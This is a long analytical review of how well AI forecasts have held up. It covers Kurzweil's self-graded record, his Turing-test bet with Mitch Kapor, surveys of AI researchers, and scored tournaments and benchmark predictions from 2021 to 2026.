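Armstrong and colleagues were much less impressed by how Kurzweil graded himself. Reviews he commissioned or carried out gave him 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. The researchers concluded that he doesn't use feedback well, and that people should pay more attention to his model than to his judgement.

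They thought only part of the model deserved this attention. To test the law of accelerating returns, they asked whether it would have held if history had gone a little differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have begun a small industrial revolution, so they found it implausible that one law determines the pace of both evolution and technology. They found it much harder to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the last fifty years without exponential progress in computing. The 2009 score therefore supports extending trends in computing but gives little support to the wider theory.

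Armstrong organised a second scoring in 2020, for the 2019 predictions, and the results were much worse. The 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements, calling about 24% of the statements true or weakly true and 52% flatly false. Five statements were rated false by every volunteer who assessed them, and all five were about virtual reality or remote presence, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Because these predictions are closely related, they are better seen as one large mistake than as five independent ones. The highest-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still exist, followed by one about strong encryption and continuing fights over privacy.

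Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in many places in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person, and an exponential curve for computing power doesn't measure that preference.

The lowest score comes from a software engineer who in 2022 graded the predictions listed on Kurzweil's Wikipedia page. Of the 59 he could grade, only 4 (7%) passed. Several of those 4 were quite safe, such as the prediction that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse.

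| Scorer | Predictions | Share counted as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | about 24% |
| Strict grader | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% |

### Why the scores differ

Most of the gap between the 94% and 7% scores for Kurzweil's record comes from how the scorers treated predictions that were partly right. Part of it also comes from which predictions they scored. The predictions on the 2019 list were made twice as far ahead as those on the 2009 list, and Wikipedia's list mixes several books and dates.

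Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The strict grader marked this false because only the book-sized computers were in common use. A generous grader could call it weakly true, and one who split it into four statements would record one hit and three misses. Strict grading especially penalises detailed predictions. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all four come true is only 41%.

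Predictions that come true late are also hard to grade. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages early in this century. They didn't work well by then, but phones now routinely translate conversations. He deserves credit for seeing where technology was heading, but for judging timelines the prediction has to count as a miss because it came true late.

Vague wording can raise or lower a score. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on the 2009 results, pointed out that graders who misunderstand a prediction are likely to mark it false, because most random claims about the future are false. But a vague prediction also gives a charitable grader, or its author, more ways to call it true.

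The same assessments can produce different totals depending on whether they are counted individually or averaged for each statement, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle when graders disagree. In the 2019 exercise, 12% of all assessments were "true", but only three of the 105 statements (3%) had an average closer to "true" than to "weakly true". The strict grader preferred averaging and thought the 12% was misleading. However, averaging also makes the failures look milder, since 52% of assessments rated a statement clearly false but only 32 statements (30%) were clearly false on average.

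Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a kinder view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He grouped "true" with "weakly true" and placed Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with notable hits. He was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, so he had a reason to be generous. A useful comparison comes from Arb Research, which at his request scored forecasts made at least thirty years ahead by three science fiction writers. It found that Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%.

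Arb Research also rated how difficult each prediction was. On the difficult ones, Asimov's score rose slightly to 48%, while Heinlein's fell to 6%, or one out of 17, because most of his successes had been easy predictions. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for Kurzweil, so we can't tell whether his 42% is more like Asimov's record or Heinlein's. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's predictions very bold, while the strict grader thought the successful ones were mostly dull. Both could be right if the bold ones failed.

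His confidence is easier to judge. About 48% of the 2009 assessments were favourable, excluding those the volunteers couldn't classify. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, but if he had given every statement a 94% chance, to match the score he later gave himself, his Brier score would have been about 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. Someone can have real insight into where technology is going and still get a bad Brier score by being far too confident.

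### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is still unresolved. In his first book, written in the 1980s, he expected machine intelligence to become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of this century. By 1999 he had narrowed this to 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the 2005 version, in which he expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and takes this to show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. O'Keefe's profile gives 2027 instead, but Kurzweil returned to 2029 and kept it in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

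Kurzweil gave his reasons most fully in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), and they have had mixed success. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations a second, and said that ordinary silicon chips would reach this before 2020. The fastest supercomputers passed it by 2013. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years. Those scanners don't exist, and today's AI didn't come from copying the brain. But he also said that an AI with basic language skills would improve by reading all human literature and millions of websites. This is fairly close to how developers train language models, although the models also learn their basic language skills from the text.

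So the date could turn out right even though Kurzweil was wrong about the main route to it. In December 2026 it looks much more plausible than it did to most people in 2002, although models are still weaker at open-ended work. His other forecasts for the same period now look less plausible. O'Keefe reports that Kurzweil expected poverty, disease and reliance on fossil fuels to be gone by the time a child born in 2007 finished college, around 2029. He seems to have predicted software much better than medicine, manufacturing or society.

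### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

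*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a much harder test than most people imagine. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each side of the wager has one representative on the committee, and those two choose the third member. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews per trial. Everyone may lie about their life, which helps the computer because it has to invent a life story.

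To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. This second condition is stricter than it looks, because a computer that the judges couldn't distinguish from the foils could still fail up to half the time by chance. It would be equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking and must finish in the top two of four, although ties would help. Each session includes at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide.

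Kapor's main argument was about experience. He said that a computer without a human's body, emotions and self-awareness couldn't fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". He also disputed that a machine could learn what it needed from books. He thought most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it without ever writing it down, so a machine that scanned a library would become an "idiot savant".

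Language models have greatly weakened the second argument. They have no bodies and have learned mostly from text, but they write convincingly about the taste of food or the pain of a breakup. People have evidently put far more of their experience into writing than Kapor thought, or a machine needs less of that experience to imitate them. His first argument has held up better, because sounding convincing to an unsuspecting reader is much easier than getting through two hours of questioning by a suspicious expert.

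Kapor also explained Kurzweil's optimism psychologically, telling O'Keefe that it came from "a religious impulse". This has the same weakness as explaining experts' doubts by scientist's pessimism, because Kurzweil could have a religious impulse and still be right about 2029.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He didn't claim victory, and he expected a long period of dubious claims that programs had passed.

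The 2025 results are much stronger. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The judges were students and paid online volunteers. Kapor's interviews would last two hours, which gives small slips more time to add up, and a committee would choose the judges. GPT-4.5 is also an old model, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a current one would do in either format.

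The bet had no declared winner in April 2026, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. Forecasters mostly favour him. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters taking part. A few months earlier, traders on the prediction market Manifold had put the chance at 60% in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

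Even the higher number is uncertain. Metaculus also asks when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. In October 2025 the median answer was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033, which implies a less than 75% chance of a pass before 2030. The two questions have different rules, but the bet's test is also long and adversarial, so it is odd that forecasters are so much more confident about it.

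Kurzweil could also lose the bet for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Companies generally train their assistants to say that they are AI, and gain little from making one that can hide this for two hours. A machine could match people at most intellectual work and still give itself away by knowing too much or typing too well. Kurzweil maintains that a machine without fully human intelligence could not use simpler tricks to pass a properly designed test. If he is right, a win for him would be strong evidence of human-level AI, but a win for Kapor would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't arrived.

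## What surveys and collections of AI predictions show about experts

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, so his record can't show whether experts as a group have known more than other people about when AI would arrive. We could test this by comparing the dates experts and non-experts gave for human-level AI, but it hasn't arrived, so only dates that have already passed can be marked wrong. This favours the sceptics in every comparison so far. For example, we already know that a prediction of 1978 was wrong, but we can't yet mark 2150 wrong, even if human-level AI ends up arriving in 2030.

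### The early optimists and their doubters

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave no date for human-level AI in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which people who distrust AI experts often cite first. They hoped only for a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer. Their view of the obstacles looks worse today than their timetable. They accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, such as the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory.

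Even so, Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The people who wrote it had experience turning complicated problems into working models. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder for them.

Simon and Allen Newell made bolder predictions in a lecture they wrote together, which Simon gave in 1957 and a journal published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four of them. Two were that a computer would become chess champion and that a computer would prove an important new theorem, both of which Dreyfus later attacked. They also expected that within ten years critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music composed by a computer, and that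 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

None of this had happened by 1967. The chess prediction came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is indisputably important. Critics still disagree about the music. The prediction about psychology has failed, and it was the only one about how scientists would work rather than what computers could do.

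Some people who knew the subject doubted the chess prediction at the time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind it and remembers laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". He or she was recalling this long afterwards, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources and found written evidence of several other doubters.

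Claude Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He was sceptical even though he warned in the same article that people's forecasts are too conservative, because they extrapolate in straight lines while science tends to grow exponentially. Kurzweil made the same argument decades later.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told a 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy and Minsky both tried to make him more optimistic. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

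Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". But some of the optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, sixteen years later than his first date.

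Most early AI papers gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to publish one. The failed predictions show that some leading experts were badly wrong, but if Muehlhauser is right, those predictions are a poor guide to what experts in general believed.

### What Michie's respondents thought

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll in 1973 that gives a better idea of general opinion. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. About 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty.

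Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers to this question in Michie's poll. The best-known collection of AI predictions contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. She argues that if the two groups disagreed, the famous optimists were the outliers.

We can now score these answers more fully than Grace could. If we treat the share of respondents who expected AI by a given year as the group's probability, the 1972 poll gave human-level AI a 27% chance of arriving by 1992 and a 59% chance by 2022. It did not arrive by either date, so the Brier scores are 0.07 and 0.35. The group did well over twenty years, but over fifty it did worse than someone who answered 50%. Because both scores are for a single event, they are weak evidence of how good the respondents were at forecasting in general.

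AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says the published account of the poll barely describes the method and does not make clear whether Michie ran it himself. Respondents could choose from only about five answers, so people who expected AI in 35 years may have picked fifty. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly between twenty and fifty years, the median expected date was about 2014.

The poll supports the view that experts are more cautious when someone asks all of them than when the most enthusiastic volunteer a date. But it came fifteen years after Simon's lecture, and everyone in the field had seen his deadline pass, so some of the difference must come from what researchers had learned in between.

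### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

The most influential evidence against experts came from a much larger collection. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if it was a range, the 50% date if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey.

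Over a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The share was 34% among the 62 predictions they labelled "expert" and 39% among the 33 they labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and from people who had already been proved wrong.

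They also tested the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this explanation, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

The comparison with failed predictions was always weak. By 2012, a prediction made in 1980 could have failed only if it put AI less than 32 years away, so the failures were bound to cluster at short timelines. The comparison between experts and non-experts was also weak, even on the paper's own figures, because with samples of 62 and 33, chance could easily hide a real difference of ten percentage points.

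The comparison between experts and non-experts also rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public database had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for "expert authority", one of eight ways a person might have reached a prediction, and that column marked exactly 62 predictions, the same as the paper's number of experts. An AI researcher who used a model to get a date didn't count as relying on expert authority, while a journalist who repeated an expert's opinion apparently did. Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert.

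Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the claim in their 2014 paper. Armstrong supplied a new breakdown of the predictions, sorted by who made them, for Grace's post.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
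| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, and outsiders expect AI latest. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions would produce every figure in the table. If those are the actual sizes, the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight. Even if AGI researchers and other AI researchers thought alike, chance would then produce a gap as large as the one between them (54% against 27%) about one time in six.

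The predictions aren't independent either. Muehlhauser looked at an edited version of the collection with 65 individual predictions. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, 23 came from interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012, and five came from the earliest AI scientists. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled the original collection, and they may have found the predictions that circulated in their own networks. The group differences that AI Impacts reported in 2015 come from the same collection, so they aren't separate confirmation.

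The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more. Judging by the new table, outsiders probably expected AI later than specialists did. To learn which group was right, a forecaster has to wait or find questions that have already been settled.

### The large surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask instead of collecting whatever predictions people happened to publish. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2040–2050 and 90% by 2075.

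The largest series of surveys began in 2016, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the first three rounds. Each round asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines could do the same for every occupation.

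| Year | People who answered | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the two events 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Respondents may have thought the two events were less closely connected than this, or the surrounding questions may have influenced them. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons and others, and were invited to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over.

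A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the probability of machines doing every task by fixed years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities. In 2023, answers to the first wording put a 50% chance 34 years away, while answers to the second put it 17 years away. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore accurately quote dates as far apart as 2116 and 2040 from the same survey of AI researchers.

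Comparing surveys with the same wording is safer, because an effect that pushes every year's answers in one direction mostly cancels out. The date for every task moved forward by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the following year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump. (A survey in 2019 can't fill the gap. As a discussion of *2022 ai expert survey results* explains, it changed the main definitions, although people who had also answered in 2016 got their original questions again.)

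ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and is a plausible cause of the change in forecasts. But its methods had been public for years, and specialists should have needed the product less than other people did to see what those methods could do. A forecaster who relied on the 2022 survey would have used a date that the same profession largely abandoned within sixteen months.

The surveys also give little support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The predicted date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and became earlier in later ones. If researchers had kept predicting the same distance, it would have moved to 2067 by 2022 and 2068 by 2023.

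In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. By contrast, most of Hanson's small group reported no acceleration. The survey's respondents also estimated how far their area had come towards human level. When Grace and colleagues projected those answers forward in a straight line, the median area needed another 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about every task, so the conflict Grace had noticed in earlier surveys had mostly disappeared. The 19-year projection is still far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

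### Who answers

With a response rate of 15%, optimists could have answered more often than sceptics. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, describes how the team tried to prevent this. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers individually, paid respondents, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few people left because they disliked the topic.

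The team could also use public information to compare respondents with people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer, and those who did answer gave earlier dates for machines doing every task. Correcting for that would make the overall forecast earlier. But the team couldn't look up the opinions of people who hadn't replied, and some sceptics may have ignored the invitation because they thought the questions were silly. The *FAQ* calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

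The survey is also getting old, since its answers date from October 2023. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but the results were not yet out when she wrote the *FAQ*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, still gave 2047 as the researchers' median date, which may no longer reflect what experts think.

### Milestones that came early and late

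The narrower questions in these surveys are more useful for judging experts, because the correct answers to some of them are now known. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that 33 of 39 tasks would be feasible within ten years. The six they expected later included proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis came three years after the survey, at least seven years before the researchers' even-odds date.

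The experts surveyed also underestimated how soon language models could write code. According to the 80,000 Hours review, the 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs from a description in about 2027. In 2023, when models could arguably do this already, the estimate was still 2025.

Other milestones took longer than expected. In 2016 the typical respondent expected a machine to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* within about three years, and to fold laundry as well as a shop worker within about six. Machines did neither in that time. Respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. Part of that shift may come from the form of the question. It asked how many years remained, even for tasks machines had already done, so respondents couldn't easily give a date in the past.

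Researchers expected too much from robots and some games and too little from language models and mathematics. If immersion in current problems made them uniformly pessimistic, as Kurzweil says, machines should have reached nearly all the milestones early. A forecaster can't correct such mixed errors by moving every expert date in the same direction.

The forecasts for individual tasks also fit poorly with the overall date. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for AI doing all tasks became thirteen years earlier, but the dates for 32 individual tasks became only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them became later. These results can be consistent, because the overall date depends on the hardest tasks, which might not be on the list. But if the researchers had based their overall forecast on individual tasks, the dates for those tasks should have changed more. It looks more as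 if the researchers had changed their general impression of AI and then answered the questions about particular tasks much as before.

A later panel made similar errors about software. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems, about five years before the experts had expected a score like that. The problems change over time, so a later set might be harder.

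The same institute asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. AI met the condition in 2026, so the 81% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast gets 0.49. Both forecasts came from the same panel, so a reader who knew only that a forecast came from an expert would have learned very little about how good it was.

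## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021, scored

Since 2021 several groups have asked experts and generalists long lists of dated questions about AI. Many of the dates have now passed, so the answers can show how well a panel forecasts, which a single question about a Millennium Prize problem can't. Most of the questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to measure what a model can do. Reaching a benchmark score matters far less than reaching human-level AI would, but people can agree much more easily on whether it has happened.

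Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started an early contest of this kind in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found even that pace hard to believe. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022. (The same forecasters expected slightly too much progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, so they didn't underestimate everything.)

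The contest ran until 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Knowing the field seems to have helped, although Steinhardt is only one specialist and the questions covered only a few benchmarks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

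A much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, mostly after Minerva's result was public. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that would persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

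Overall, the superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

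Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages.

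| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts did better, but both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% throughout.

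The last column shows how strongly each outcome favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence. But three of the four rows are about language models answering written questions, and the fourth is about mathematics, which MATH also covers. One fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, would produce all four surprises. Together, the four outcomes are probably not much stronger evidence than one of them alone.

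The experts' forecasts about climate technology are another reason not to credit them with special knowledge of AI. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

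The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in one field and less accurate in the other. They may have understood AI better. They may also just have been more optimistic about the technologies they worked with, one of which happened to advance quickly. Thirty-eight questions are too few to distinguish these explanations.

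Two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue, were also more accurate than the individual forecasters. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

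The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91), so another five years without AGI would do very little to show which group was right about it.

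### Closer forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, a different group made much better forecasts. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored their answers.

Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench tests research engineering, on a scale where 1 is human expert level. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses cybersecurity challenges, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. The last column shows the median forecaster's expected gain divided by the actual gain.

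| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Another 22 people, who answered the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, expected 42.4%, which was also very close to the actual result.

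Several things had changed since 2022. The questions looked only a year ahead, so there was less time for errors to build up. The forecasters had also watched two years of rapid progress that the tournament's participants hadn't seen. For FrontierMath they had a particularly useful clue, because o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Predicting 40% from 24% is a lot easier than predicting it from 2%. (The organisers updated the starting scores only some weeks after the survey opened, so some people may have worked from the old ones.)

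The respondents were an unusual group too. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. A sceptic could say they always predict fast progress, so their forecasts were bound to look accurate in a year when progress was fast.

The scores give that objection little support. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. But nearly everyone in the survey expected them by 2040, so the comparison is mostly among people with fairly short timelines. Nobody put the same questions to a large group of people who thought human-level AI was a century away.

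A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, which reveals some of the reasoning behind the misses. On Cybench, several said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Sceptics often reason the same way when they infer from a task's difficulty that AI will take a long time to master it. Other respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as they had on other benchmarks, but actual scores rose more slowly.

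No single rule would have fixed both errors. A common way to compare gains at different points on a percentage scale is to measure the change in the odds of solving a problem. Those odds rose about eightfold during the year on Cybench and OSWorld, but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% to a rise in the rating for models acting autonomously, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But it thinks the bigger reason for the miss was that they didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating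 a threat, which was enough to raise the rating.

### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

Despite the good results for 2025, forecasters still could not reliably predict AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In his assessment, superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

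Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists the panel's members as over 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

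He expected faster progress than most of the panel. He predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but about eight months earlier AI Digest's respondents had given a median forecast of 40% by the end of 2025, which was more accurate.

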